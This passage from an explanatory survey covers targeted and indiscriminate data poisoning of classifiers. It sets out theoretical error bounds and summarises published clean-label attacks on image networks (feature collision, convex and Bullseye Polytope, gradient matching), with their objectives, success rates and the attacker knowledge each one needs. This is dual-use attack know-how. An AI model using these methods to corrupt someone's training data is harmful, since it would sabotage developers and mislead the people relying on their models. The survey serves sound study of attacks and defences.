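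Hanneke and colleagues found a number of parts for which they could prove in advance that most margins would be large. Their learner makes about $7\eta n$ parts, each with about $1/(7\eta)$ examples. The attacker can reach at most $\eta n$ parts, which is no more than a sixth of them after rounding. A good learner trained on an honest part of that size has an error of at most about $7d\eta$. A sixth or more of the honest models can therefore be wrong on the same input for at most a fraction $6 \times 7d\eta = 42\,d\eta$ of inputs. On every other input, less than a third of all the models are wrong even after the attack, so the vote is correct.

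The size of each part depends on η but not on $n$. At an η of 1%, each model trains on about 15 examples, whether the developer has ten thousand examples or ten million. If the attacker's share stays the same, more data increases the number of voting models but doesn't make each one better.

Gao and colleagues proved that if the attacker's share shrinks as the data grow, any set of rules learnable from clean data remains learnable under targeted poisoning, and the learner can also supply certificates. In the simplest version of their method, the learner splits $n$ training examples, of which the attacker controls up to $b$, into $\sqrt{bn}$ parts. If the attacker controls 100 examples in a million, that gives 10,000 parts of 100 examples each, and the poison reaches at most 1% of them. As the attacker's share of the data shrinks, the parts get larger and the poisoned share of parts gets smaller.

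Some other learners have a simple certificate. A nearest-neighbour classifier labels an input by a vote among the most similar training examples, so an attacker can change its answer only by overturning that vote. Gao and colleagues showed that the number of examples the attacker must replace is half the margin, rounded up. If eleven neighbours vote 9 to 2, four replacements are enough, regardless of the training set's size.

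### Why learning fine detail is dangerous

Gao and colleagues also proved that an attacker with a fixed share of the data, however small, can defeat any learner that becomes perfect with enough clean data. Their example has two horizontal circles in three-dimensional space, one at height 1 whose points are all labeled positive and one at height −1 whose points are all labeled negative. The learner looks for a plane through the origin that separates the two labels, so $d$ is 3.

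The attacker takes a target point on one circle and flips the labels on a short arc around it and on the directly opposite arc of the other circle. A tilted plane now separates the poisoned data perfectly, so the data show no sign of tampering. A learner that fits the data closely finds a rule like this one and gets the target wrong. The same attack works for any target on either circle.

With η at 0.1%, the two arcs hold about 0.07% of the data, so an untargeted attacker who picked a pair of arcs in advance would cause about that much error. A targeted attacker can move the arcs to wherever the test input will be, so the targeted risk is close to 100% once the training set is large enough. Each input here has a definite correct label, which the attacker could find out by looking at the input, so the entire gain comes from knowing the input.

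This result and the upper bound of $42\,d\eta$, which is 12.6% here, concern different learners, so they do not contradict each other. Each model in Hanneke and colleagues' vote trains on about 143 examples, too few to learn an arc with 0.07% of the data. Such a learner never becomes perfect, even on unlimited clean data. It would also miss a genuine exception of the same size, because it cannot distinguish it from poison. This is consistent with Gao and colleagues' suggestion that models that memorize their data may be more vulnerable to targeted poisoning.

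In some settings, the attacker needs a smaller share of the data as the number of dimensions $D$ rises. Gao and colleagues considered points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, with a plane through the centre dividing the two labels. Nearly all of such a sphere lies close to any given plane through its centre, so rotating the plane slightly can change the label of almost any chosen point. If the learner has to separate the labels with a plane and would become accurate when trained on clean data, an attacker with a share of $20/\sqrt{D}$ can succeed against 99% of points. In a million dimensions, this is 2% of the data. They also proved that 99% of points are safe when the share is at most $1/(502\sqrt{D})$, which is 0.0002% in a million dimensions. These two shares differ by a factor of about 10,000, and the results do not cover the range between them.

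### Certifying that an answer is correct

A voting certificate shows only that an attacker could not have changed the answer, which may still be wrong. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2022), in *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks*, give the example of a classifier that answers "negative" to everything. Poison never changes its answers, so it qualifies for this kind of certificate against any amount of poison. They designed a learner that certifies correctness instead.

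Suppose a filter has 10,000 training emails and a new email arrives. The best rule that would label it spam makes 40 mistakes on the training data, and the best rule that would label it legitimate makes 350. If the email were legitimate, the true rule would make at least 350 mistakes. The true rule makes mistakes only on examples that an attacker has altered, so "spam" is correct unless the attacker altered at least 350 examples, or 3.5% of the data.

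When the two numbers are equal, the learner gives no answer, as would happen with coin 7 after the attacker had balanced its heads and tails. An attacker who stays within the budget can no longer cause a confident wrong answer but can still prevent the learner from answering. That may be enough for the bid attack, since the rival's bid could end up in the "unsure" folder.

Balcan and colleagues also showed that such a learner can certify exactly those inputs on which the true rule agrees with every rule that differs from it on at most $2\eta$ of the honest examples. No method with the same guarantee can certify more, because the attacker can make two such rules look equally plausible by relabelling half of the examples on which they disagree. For linear rules and evenly spread data in nine dimensions, the learner can certify more than 80% of inputs when $\eta$ is 1%, given enough data. By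 the same formula, the guaranteed share falls to about 34% in 100 dimensions.

The guarantee requires the true rule to be in the set that the learner considers, which nobody can promise for real email. Balcan and colleagues extended the method to cases where no rule is perfect, but the learner may then be wrong on inputs that every good rule in the set also gets wrong. Finding the best rule with a given answer can also be slow. For linear rules and certain well-behaved distributions of data, they found a faster method. It first uses an earlier defence against untargeted noise to produce a rule with an error of order η, which limits how many inputs the attacker can spoil. It then uses that rule's answer only on inputs where all similar rules agree with it, because the attacker could have aimed at the others.

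### When some error is unavoidable

So far, each input has had one correct label. In practice, two people may label the same newsletter differently, so even the best rule sometimes disagrees with the label. Researchers call this the agnostic setting and measure a learner by its excess error, which is its error minus the error of the best available rule.

The extreme case is a fair coin. The learner sees 10,000 tosses and predicts that the next toss will match the majority. Without poisoning, it is wrong 50% of the time, and an attacker who does not know the next toss cannot change this.

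Now suppose the attacker knows that the next toss will be heads, and changes 100 heads in the training data to tails. The number of heads in 10,000 fair tosses has a mean of 5,000 and a standard deviation of 50. Tails will be in the majority after the change unless the original tosses included at least 5,100 heads, two standard deviations above the mean. The attacker therefore makes the learner wrong about 98% of the time. With more tosses, the attacker needs to change a smaller share of them, because the standard deviation grows only as the square root of $n$. With a million tosses, changing 1,000 of them, or 0.1%, has the same effect.

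Hanneke and colleagues showed that every deterministic learner, meaning one that always gives the same answer for the same data, has this weakness for some coin. If the learner predicts tails after seeing only heads, or heads after seeing only tails, it fails without any attack. Otherwise, as the coin's probability of heads rises from 0 to 1, the learner's probability of predicting heads on honest data also goes from 0 to 1. That probability changes continuously, so for some coin it is exactly one half.

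For that coin, a random training set is equally likely to lead to either prediction. A theorem by Michel Talagrand then implies that changing a small fraction of the tosses in nearly any training set can reverse the prediction. For $n$ tosses, about $\sqrt{n \ln(2n)}$ changes are enough with probability at least $1 - 1/n$. With 10,000 tosses, about 315 changes, or 3.2%, make the learner wrong at least 99.99% of the time.

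This is less alarming when the labels contain little noise. Hanneke and colleagues also found a deterministic learner whose error is at most a constant multiple of the best rule's error, plus a term of order $d\eta$. For example, if a coin lands heads 1% of the time, an attacker would have to change nearly half of the tosses to reverse the majority. The danger comes from inputs whose labels are close to evenly split, because changing a small fraction of those labels can reverse the majority.

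### What randomness buys

A learner can weaken the attack on the fair coin by making some of its choices at random. Suppose it picks 101 of the 10,000 tosses at random and predicts their majority. Only about one of the attacker's 100 altered tosses is likely to be in this sample. That changes the majority only if the sample was almost tied, so the error rises from 50% to about 58% instead of 98%.

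The sample must not be too small, since the learner also needs to do well on biased coins. With a sample of $k$ tosses, the attacker can add an error of order $\eta\sqrt{k}$. Even without an attack, mistakes about which side is more likely add an error of order $1/\sqrt{k}$. The two errors are about equal when $k$ is $1/\eta$, which makes both of order $\sqrt{\eta}$.

*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) proved that this is the best possible, apart from logarithmic factors, and extended it to general sets of rules. For a set with VC dimension $d$, the best achievable excess error is of order $\sqrt{d\eta}$.

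For a single coin, the lower bound again comes from how the learner's frequency of predicting heads changes with the coin's probability of heads. With η at 1%, a reasonable learner must usually predict tails for a coin that lands heads 40% of the time and heads for one that lands heads 60% of the time, or it loses accuracy even without an attack. The attacker can make a coin look one percentage point more or less likely to land heads, so the range between these coins can be divided into ten steps of two points each. If the learner's frequency of predicting heads rises from 10% to 90% over the range, it rises by at least eight points on one of the steps. The attacker uses the coin in the middle of that step and makes it look less likely to land heads when the next toss will be heads, and more likely when it will be tails. This adds about four percentage points of error. In general, there are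 about $1/\sqrt{\eta}$ steps, so the attacker can add error of order $\sqrt{\eta}$ on one of them.

For $d$ coins, the attacker concentrates the budget on the coin that comes next, which turns η into $d\eta$ as before. If the attacker set the biases according to a pattern, the learner might work out the target coin's bias from the other coins. In their proof, Chornomaz and colleagues therefore draw each bias independently at random, so that the other coins carry no information about the target.

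Taking a random sample works for coins, but other learning algorithms can be much more sensitive to one or two poisoned examples in the sample. For a finite set of $m$ rules, the researchers use a different method. The learner picks a rule $h$ at random with probability

$$\Pr[h] \propto e^{-t L(h)}, \qquad t = \sqrt{\frac{\log m}{\eta}}$$

where $L(h)$ is the share of training examples that $h$ gets wrong. Good rules are much more likely than bad ones, and on average the chosen rule's training error exceeds the best by at most $\log m / t = \sqrt{\eta \log m}$. The attacker can change each $L(h)$ by at most η, and so can change its weight by a factor of at most $e^{t\eta}$. Since $t\eta$ is also $\sqrt{\eta \log m}$, the attacker has little influence on the choice when this quantity is small. For an infinite set of rules, the learner first uses a small random part of the data to select a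 finite collection that represents the set well, and $d$ then takes the place of $\log m$, up to logarithmic factors.

Chornomaz and colleagues proved that a suitable learner keeps the same guarantee even if the attacker knows its random choices. Suppose that η is 1% and the learner predicts heads when the share of heads in the data exceeds a threshold picked at random between 40% and 60%. For a fair coin, the attacker can move the share by one percentage point, which matters only if the threshold is within about one point of 50%. Even if the attacker knows the threshold, the error rises only from 50% to about 55%. The attacker can't choose a coin whose bias matches the threshold, as it could against a deterministic learner, because the coin's bias is fixed before the learner picks the threshold.

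The table compares the attackers in the worst case, given enough training data.

| Setting | Attacker who does not know the test example | Attacker who knows the input and its label |
|---|---|---|
| Some rule is always right | Error of order $\eta$ | Error of order $d\eta$ |
| Some error is unavoidable, deterministic learner | Excess error of order $\eta$ | Total error close to 100% for some distributions |
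| Some error is unavoidable, randomized learner | Excess error of order $\eta$ | Excess error of order $\sqrt{d\eta}$, up to logarithmic factors |

With $d = 10$ and η at 0.01%, the three orders of magnitude are 0.01%, 0.1% and about 3%. The constants again make the real figures uncertain. For their randomized learner, Chornomaz and colleagues prove an upper bound of $36\sqrt{d\eta}\,\log(e/(d\eta))$, which drops below 50% only when $d\eta$ is under about one in a million. They also show that collecting more data does not remove the problem, because for every learner there is a single distribution on which the attacker can force an excess error of order $\sqrt{d\eta}$ at infinitely many training set sizes.

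### What the attacker has to know

The targeted attacker in these results knows the test input, its label, the learning algorithm and the entire training set. Assuming that the attacker knows the label is the hardest of these to justify when labels are partly random. In the fair-coin example there is only one possible input, so knowing it doesn't help the attacker, and the increase from 50% to 98% comes entirely from knowing how a future toss will land.

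Suppose instead that the attacker knows the coin's bias but not the next toss. The attacker's best plan is to make the less likely side look more likely. If a coin lands heads 51% of the time, changing 100 heads to tails in 10,000 tosses makes the majority-vote learner choose the wrong side about half the time. A wrong choice raises the learner's chance of error from 49% to 51%, so the attack adds one percentage point on average. No other bias gives the attacker much more. The near-total failure of deterministic learners on noisy labels is therefore a poor model of an attacker who can foresee the input but not its random label. This objection does not apply to the attack on the two circles or to the bid attack, where the attacker knows that the rival's email is legitimate.

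Access to the training set matters less in the simple examples. To attack coin 7, the attacker only has to know which way it lands and be able to change its examples. To attack an arbitrary deterministic learner, however, the attacker may need to see all the data to find the few changes that reverse the prediction. Few outsiders could do that, and they can usually only add examples, not replace other people's. If coin 7 has 200 honest tosses, adding 100 false ones still leaves an honest majority, and a tie takes 200. Those 200 are about 2% of the enlarged training set, compared with 1% when the attacker can replace examples. The attacker needs twice as many false examples but keeps most of the advantage of knowing which coin will be tested.

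The bounds also describe the worst data distribution for each learner, and attacks may do much less damage on a real one. With 50 equally common coins and an η of 0.1%, the targeted attacker achieves nothing against a majority vote, although the same budget does harm when most of the coins are rare. For large neural networks, the bounds are usually uninformative. The VC dimension of such a network is typically at least comparable to the number of its adjustable weights, so with a million weights, $d\eta$ reaches 1 when the attacker controls one example in a million. The theory then allows any amount of damage, including none. It also can't be used to predict which of two photographs would be easier to attack, although experiments find large differences between photographs.

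## Experiments that poison image classifiers against one chosen picture

The bounds rule out almost nothing for neural networks, so researchers have had to measure what targeted poisoning can do to them. Most have used photographs. In a typical experiment, they choose one test picture, such as an otter, and a wrong label for it, such as "Labrador retriever". They alter some of the training pictures of Labradors so slightly that a person would still call them Labradors. Then they train a new network on the altered set and check whether it labels the otter a Labrador. They don't alter the otter picture or include it in the training data.

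### A problem inside a problem

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, write the attacker's task as two optimization problems, one inside the other. The training set has $N$ pictures $x_i$ with labels $y_i$. The attacker adds pixel changes $\Delta_i$ to $\eta N$ of the pictures and leaves the rest alone. If $x_t$ is the target picture and $y'$ is the wrong label that the attacker wants, the task is

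$$\min_{\Delta}\; \ell\big(F(x_t;\theta(\Delta)),\,y'\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta(\Delta)\in\arg\min_{\theta}\,\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(F(x_i+\Delta_i;\theta),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $F(x;\theta)$ is the network's output for picture $x$, and $\theta$ stands for the network's internal numbers, or parameters. The loss $\ell$ is small when the output matches the label. In the right half, the developer looks for parameters that fit the training set. In the left half, the attacker picks pixel changes so that those parameters give the target the wrong label. No pixel may change by more than $\varepsilon$, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, so that the poisons still look clean.

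An attacker who could also write labels could simply add the otter picture with the label "Labrador". Large networks can fit almost any training set, so they would learn this example too. The clean-label condition rules that out, so the attacker has to get the same effect from pictures of real Labradors.

The pixel changes are hard to choose because they only affect the target's classification through training. To find out whether brightening one pixel helps, the attacker would have to retrain the network or differentiate through all of training, which takes more than 15,000 steps even in the small experiments described below. The attacker also doesn't know the random numbers the developer's network starts from, so a poison that works in one training run may fail in the next. Researchers have therefore replaced the full problem with easier ones. Geiping and colleagues estimate that even MetaPoison,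 which differentiates through only a few training steps at a time, would need over 500 GPU-days to poison a data set of a million pictures.

### Feature collision

The last layer of an image classifier is a simple linear rule. It works on a list of numbers, called features, that the earlier layers compute from the picture. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, made poisons that look like one class to a person but have the features of the target. If $f(x)$ is the list of features, $t$ is the target and $b$ is an ordinary picture from the class the attacker wants, the poison is

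$$p=\arg\min_x\;\|f(x)-f(t)\|^2+\beta\,\|x-b\|^2$$

The first term pulls the poison's features towards those of the target, the second keeps its pixels close to those of $b$, and $\beta$ sets the balance between them. A person labels the poison correctly, giving it the same label as $b$. To fit that label, the developer's training algorithm has to move the decision boundary until the poison is on the right side, and the target usually ends up on that side too because its features are almost the same.

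In Shafahi and colleagues' first experiment, the developer freezes a finished network and trains only a new last layer, a common shortcut called transfer learning. The researchers used 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish and added a single poison, so η was about 0.06%. They repeated the attack on 1,099 targets, and it worked every time. Held-out accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average, from 99.5%. The researchers warn against expecting 100% success in general. Their last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 examples to fit, so it could always fit the poison exactly.

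The attack is much weaker when the developer retrains all the layers. The poison and the target have similar features only in the old network, and retraining changes how the network computes features. In a trial with one poisoned frog and a target airplane, the poison's features moved back among those of the other frogs during retraining, while the airplane's features stayed where they were.

To prevent this, Shafahi and colleagues blended a faint copy of the target into each poison, at 30% opacity, and used about 50 poisons made from different pictures. They tested the attack on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny colour pictures in ten classes, 50,000 of them for training. With η at about 0.1%, the attack made the network label a bird as a dog in about 60% of 30 trials. In these trials, the developer's network started from its earlier parameters and trained for only ten more passes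 through the data.

### Gradient matching

Geiping and colleagues attacked networks that start from random parameters. At each training step, the algorithm computes the gradient of the loss, which is the direction in parameter space that would increase the loss fastest, and moves the parameters a little in the opposite direction. If the otter picture were in the training data with the label "Labrador", it would contribute a gradient of its own. The attacker can't put it there, but can adjust the Labrador pictures until their combined gradient points the same way. The attacker minimizes

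$$\mathcal B(\Delta)=1-\frac{\langle g_t,\,g_p\rangle}{\|g_t\|\,\|g_p\|},\qquad g_t=\nabla_\theta\,\ell\big(F(x_t;\theta),y'\big),\qquad g_p=\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{poisons}}\nabla_\theta\,\ell\big(F(x_i+\Delta_i;\theta),y_i\big)$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. Say a network has only two parameters and $g_t$ is (3, 4). If the poisons produce a gradient of (4, 3), the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96, and a step that fits the poisons also moves the target towards the wrong label. If they produce (4, −3), the cosine is 0, and the step does not help the attacker.

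A small enough training step lowers the attacker's loss whenever the angle between the target's gradient and the full training gradient is less than 90 degrees. That has to stay true throughout training, but the attacker can align the gradients only at one value of $\theta$, taken from a clean network trained in advance. In the run that Geiping and colleagues measured, the alignment stayed positive for all of training on the poisoned data, while on clean data it turned negative after the first phase.

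The researchers started from random pixel changes, improved them over 250 steps, repeated this eight times and kept the best set. On CIFAR-10, with 1% of the training images altered and no pixel value changed by more than 16 out of 255, the attack succeeded 90% of the time, averaged over ten targets with eight newly trained networks each. Feature collision succeeded 1.25% of the time in the same test. Held-out accuracy fell by about 0.1 percentage points.

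On ImageNet, which has over a million pictures in 1,000 classes, the success rate was 80% with η at 0.05% and $\varepsilon$ at 8. Geiping and colleagues generally used ten targets and trained one network for each on ImageNet, so the outcome for a single target changes the success rate by ten points.

The ImageNet attack has an η of only 0.05%, but it alters about half of the pictures in one class. All the poisons come from the class that the attacker wants the target to join, and an average ImageNet class makes up 0.1% of the data. On CIFAR-10, an η of 1% amounts to a tenth of a class.

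Both methods need the target picture before training, because the attacker uses its pixels to compute $f(t)$ in the first formula and $g_t$ in the second. The attacker also has to choose the wrong label in advance, since it determines which training pictures to alter. But neither computation uses the clean part of the training set directly, and for ImageNet the attacker can download a trained network instead of training one.

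### When the attacker's foreknowledge is imperfect

Geiping and colleagues give the example of a traveller who wants a security system to classify one piece of luggage as safe. The traveller can photograph the bag beforehand, but the system will classify a picture it takes itself, from another angle and in different light.

Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, tested a very simple version of this problem by flipping the target picture left to right after training. The success rate of feature collision fell from 92% to 7%. They also tested convex polytope, a later method that surrounds the target's features with those of several poisons. If a linear rule gives all the surrounding poisons one label, it gives the same label to everything between them. This method's success rate fell less, from 88% to 40%. The networks in both tests had trained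 without mirrored copies of the pictures, which many developers routinely add. A network trained on such copies would probably compute similar features for both versions of the target, so the drops may be larger than they would be in practice. However, a new camera angle changes a picture in more ways than a flip does.

An attacker who can photograph the object several times can plan for some of this variation. Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, changed the convex polytope method so that the target lies near the centre of the poisons instead of at the edge. With $k$ poisons and one network, and leaving out a scaling factor, they minimize

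$$\Big\|f(t)-\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}f(p_j)\Big\|^2$$

Aghakhani and colleagues then made the poisons from several pictures of the same object at once. In transfer learning, 49.56% of attacks worked on pictures of the object that the attacker had not used. They report that this improves on using a single picture by over 16%, with no extra poisons. The attacker still has to know the object, but not the exact picture.

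Not knowing the network's design, or architecture, can lower an attack's success rate just as much. When Schwarzschild and colleagues made poisons on one architecture and tested them on another, the success rate fell from 92% to 4% for feature collision and from 88% to 16% for convex polytope. Geiping and colleagues used gradient matching to make poisons on ResNet-18, with η at 1% and $\varepsilon$ at 8. The poisons succeeded 45% of the time against that design, 36% against the similar MobileNet-V2 and 8% against the older VGG11. When they made the poisons on two networks of each design, the success rates were 49%, 38% and 35%. An attacker who doesn't know the architecture but can guess a short list of candidates can therefore recover much of the loss by preparing for all of them.

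They also tried Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service whose architecture they did not know. They used one target, an otter, and stronger pixel changes ($\varepsilon = 32$). The service gave the otter the wrong label in one of five runs, but the wrong label was among its top five predictions in every run.

Knowledge of the training data seems to matter less. Shafahi and colleagues' attacker had none. Geiping and colleagues simulated a developer who collects only some of the pictures, clean and poisoned, that the attacker expected. All five attacks on ImageNet still worked after they removed a random 50% of the data, and three of the five worked after they removed 70%. When they also trained the attacker's own network on a random part of the data, four of five and three of five attacks worked, respectively. These samples are tiny, but the results suggest that the attacker doesn't need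 an exact copy of the training set.

The attacker needs to anticipate how the developer processes the pictures. Developers often crop, shift and flip training pictures at random, which is called augmentation. On CIFAR-10, gradient matching succeeded 100% of the time against a developer who didn't use augmentation and 32.5% of the time against one who did. When Geiping and colleagues applied similar random changes while making the poisons, the success rate against augmentation rose to 91.25%. This preparation takes little planning because augmentation is so common that an attacker can assume the developer uses it.

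Before most of these tests, Suciu and colleagues had raised the problem of unrealistic attackers in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018), which proposed a general framework for evaluating realistic attacks. They also introduced a targeted poisoning attack called StingRay and tested it on four classification tasks. Shafahi and colleagues objected that StingRay's poison had to fill at least 12.5% of every small batch of examples used to train the network, which an outsider has no obvious way to arrange.

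### The same attacks under common conditions

The early success rates came from very different experiments, so Schwarzschild and colleagues built a benchmark that tests the attacks under the same conditions. They chose the targets and classes at random, limited pixel changes to 8, used standard training with augmentation and averaged 100 trials for each result. The table shows their success rates on CIFAR-10 with η at 1%. In the transfer-learning tests, the developer trains a last layer on 2,500 pictures, 25 of them poisoned. In the last column, the developer trains a whole network on 50,000 pictures, 500 of them poisoned. Each figure in that column is an average over three architectures, only one of which the attacker had used.

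| Attack | Transfer learning, known network | Transfer learning, unknown network | Whole network trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
| Gradient matching | Not tested | Not tested | 26% |

An appendix gives lower figures for the first two attacks against a known network, 16% and 24%. On either set of figures, the attacks lose most of their early success under common conditions, except for Bullseye Polytope against a known network and, to a lesser extent, gradient matching. The ranking also depends on the data. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, Bullseye Polytope succeeded 44% of the time against a network trained from scratch and gradient matching 32%, in 25 trials each.

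Schwarzschild and colleagues also found that η alone does not describe an attacker's budget. When they kept η at 1% and enlarged the training set from 500 pictures to 50,000, convex polytope's success rate fell from 100% to 26%, while feature collision's rose from 46% to 78%. Two attacks with the same η are therefore hard to compare unless their training sets are about the same size.

To estimate realistic budgets, they searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and counted how many of the first 100 results came from the same source. The largest source for each class supplied 5 to 14 pictures. An attacker who controlled 10% of one class would control only 0.01% of a data set with 1,000 classes, a fifth of the smallest ImageNet budget above.

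### Easy and hard targets

These success rates are averages over different targets. Shafahi and colleagues had already noticed that some targets are easier to attack than others. Their attack worked on 70% of the 50 airplanes that the network had classified correctly but with the least confidence, compared with 53% of airplanes chosen at random.

In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took the first 100 test pictures of planes in CIFAR-10 and used gradient matching, with η at 1%, to try to get each one classified as each of the nine other classes. They trained eight networks for each of the 900 pairs of a picture and a wrong label. The mean success rate was 78.94%, but few pairs were close to it. The attack worked all eight times in 58.67% of the pairs and less than 40% of the time in 17.44%.

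They then looked for a way to predict the difficulty of a target without attacking it. Their idea was that a picture which clean networks classify correctly from early in training is hard to dislodge, while a picture whose label keeps changing is already close to a boundary. They train $M$ clean networks for $N$ passes through the data and record how often the networks get the target right:

$$\text{EPA}=\frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\big[f_{m,n}(x_t)=y_t\big]$$

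Here $f_{m,n}$ is network $m$ after $n$ passes and $y_t$ is the correct label. This measure is called ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA). The CIFAR-10 experiments used 100 networks and 40 passes, so each picture's score summarizes 4,000 predictions. Attacks worked 22% of the time on a picture of a car with an EPA of 0.9988 and 99% of the time on another with an EPA of 0.0275.

For every class, Xu and colleagues attacked the 50 pictures with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest. Among the planes, the success rate was 47.28% for the high-EPA group and 93.83% for the low-EPA group. Some successes in the low-EPA group would have happened without the poison, because clean networks already give some of these pictures the label the attacker wants, but this makes little difference to the comparison. A network gives a picture only one label, so at most one attempt in nine can succeed without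 poison, and excluding that many successful attempts altogether would lower the 93.83% only to about 93%.

A developer can't tell which pictures are easy to attack by looking at the finished network. In one test, two groups of plane pictures both had an average confidence above 99.8% at the end of training, but the attack worked on 47% of one group and 91% of the other. The groups differed in how reliably clean networks had classified them during training.

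EPA is better for identifying extreme targets than for ranking ordinary ones. Among 200 randomly chosen targets from one class, its correlation with attack success was −0.511 for Bullseye Polytope but only −0.144 for gradient matching.

EPA also takes no account of which wrong label the attacker wants, and this matters too. Planes were easiest to turn into one particular class, with a success rate of 74%, and hardest to turn into another, with 57%. For this, Xu and colleagues use the poisoning distance, which is the smallest single step that makes a clean network give the target the wanted label:

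$$\delta=\min\big\{s>0:\; f(x_t;\,\theta_c-s\,g)=y'\big\},\qquad g=\nabla_\theta\,\ell\big(F(x_t;\theta_c),y'\big)$$

The clean network has parameters $\theta_c$, and $g$ is the gradient that gradient matching tries to imitate. The step size can be found by doubling it until the label changes and then narrowing the range. Unlike EPA, the measure requires only a trained network and no training data. For planes, it averaged 0.105 for the easiest wrong label and 0.119 for the hardest, but it varied by about 0.03 to 0.04 between pictures. For horses, the average was higher for the easiest label than for the hardest.

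### What a smaller or larger budget changes

Differences between targets matter most when there is little poison. Xu and colleagues tested this with pictures of dogs, which are easy to attack at an η of 1%.

| η | Dogs with high EPA | Dogs with low EPA |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 99% |
| 0.5% | 74% | 96% |
| 0.25% | 59% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 66% |

More poison does not fully make up for a hard target. In another test, the success rate for ten hard (high-EPA) pictures was 64% at an η of 1% and 73% at 5%. For ten easy (low-EPA) pictures, it was 70% at 0.1%, a fiftieth of the larger budget.

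EPA failed to predict which targets were easy to poison on TinyImageNet. With η at 0.05%, gradient matching towards one wrong label worked 66% of the time on high-EPA pictures, 84% on middle-EPA pictures and 25% on low-EPA pictures, nearly the reverse of what EPA predicts. Xu and colleagues suspect that 500 training pictures per class are too few for the network to learn the classes well, so its predictions during training are mostly noise. Targets still varied in difficulty, but neither an attacker nor a defender could have used EPA to identify the easy ones.

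### An attacker with one victim in mind

Attackers can exploit these differences only if they can choose the target. A spammer who writes the future advertisement can draft several versions and keep the one that looks easiest to get past the filter. An attacker who wants to embarrass a developer can search the whole test set for an easy picture. The average success rate over random targets understates the danger from such attackers. The traveller with the bag and the firm bidding against a rival cannot choose their targets, so a reported success rate of 79% is too high for them if their target is hard and too low if it is easy.

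Xu and colleagues recommend reporting success on the hardest targets, the worst case for the attacker, and call this a worst-case evaluation. A developer who has to protect every picture should worry more about the easiest targets, which the researchers recommend protecting first, for instance by manual inspection. A developer who has one picture to protect needs an estimate for that picture, which an average over the hardest or easiest targets does not provide.

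Nearly all the higher success rates also come from attackers who know the architecture. Xu and colleagues give the attacker the clean training data and the training method as well, which is called a white-box test. They acknowledge that success drops sharply without this knowledge, but say white-box tests are meant to measure the strongest threat a defender might face. That is a reasonable standard for a defence, since attackers may learn more than the developer expects and their methods improve. In Schwarzschild and colleagues' benchmark, the 2018 method succeeded about 1% of the time against networks trained from scratch, and the 2020 method 26%.

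A white-box test is less useful for judging how much a real attacker must plan, because it gives the attacker most of the necessary information at the start. The traveller would have to find out or guess the scanner's architecture, get several hundred altered pictures into its training set and predict how the bag will look when it is scanned. None of the experiments in this section tested all three together.

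## Experiments that lower overall accuracy, and attacks of intermediate breadth

An attacker who wants to lower a photo classifier's overall accuracy can design the poison using a sample of pictures similar to those it will classify, without copies of the pictures themselves. In experiments on neural networks, however, untargeted attacks have usually achieved less than attacks on a single picture, even with more poison.

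### Raising the average loss

Suppose the attacker adds a set of poisons $P$ to the developer's clean training set $C$ and keeps a separate set $V$ of ordinary labelled pictures. With $F$, $\theta$ and $\ell$ as in the last section, the attacker's task is

$$\max_{P}\;\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{(x,y)\in V}\ell\big(F(x;\theta(P)),y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta(P)\in\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_{(x,y)\in C\cup P}\ell\big(F(x;\theta),y\big)$$

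The attacker now tries to raise the average loss on $V$, which represents all future inputs. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) assume that the attacker knows the training data, the network's design and the training procedure, but not the test set.

The average loss is hard to raise because a small change to the parameters that raises the loss on some pictures lowers it on others. When training on clean data reaches a minimum of the average loss, the gradients of the training pictures sum to zero. In a network with two parameters, one picture might have the gradient (3, 4) and another (−3, −4). A small step along (3, 4) raises the loss on the first picture and lowers it on the second by about the same amount, so the average hardly changes. An attacker with one target can follow that picture's gradient and ignore the other. An untargeted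 attacker has to move the parameters much further, until the increases in loss outweigh the decreases.

The clean training pictures make this harder, because they come from the same source as $V$, and parameters that fit one set tend to fit the other. Yu and Sakuma (2025) suggest in *Beyond Full Poisoning* that this conflict is why direct attempts to solve the problem do badly when the developer has some clean data. A network can much more easily misclassify one picture of an otter while fitting everything else.

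### From support vector machines to neural networks

Biggio and colleagues had worked out an attack of this kind for support vector machines by 2012. A support vector machine has one best solution for a given training set, so the attacker can calculate how the solution moves when a poison moves. If $L$ is the total training loss, its gradient with respect to $\theta$ is zero at the solution. Differentiating that condition gives

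$$\frac{\partial\theta}{\partial x_p}=-\left(\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial\theta^2}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial\theta\,\partial x_p}$$

where $x_p$ is the poison. As a simple example, take a learner that fits one number θ to 100 measurements by minimizing half the sum of the squared differences. The second derivative with respect to θ is 100 and the mixed derivative is −1, so moving one measurement by 1 moves θ by 0.01. The attacker moves the poison in the direction that raises the average loss on $V$, recalculates and repeats, then goes on to the next poison.

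According to Lu and colleagues, the original tests used only 100 training images of handwritten 1s and 7s, with η up to about 8%. The attack weakened when they enlarged the training set and kept the proportion of poison fixed.

The calculation is much harder for a neural network, because there are many possible solutions and the matrix of second derivatives has a row for every parameter. The back-gradient attack, introduced in 2017, approximates the calculation by following some of the training steps. Lu and colleagues ran it on a small convolutional network and all of MNIST, a set of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. The attack took 2,153 hours and lowered accuracy by 0.09 percentage points.

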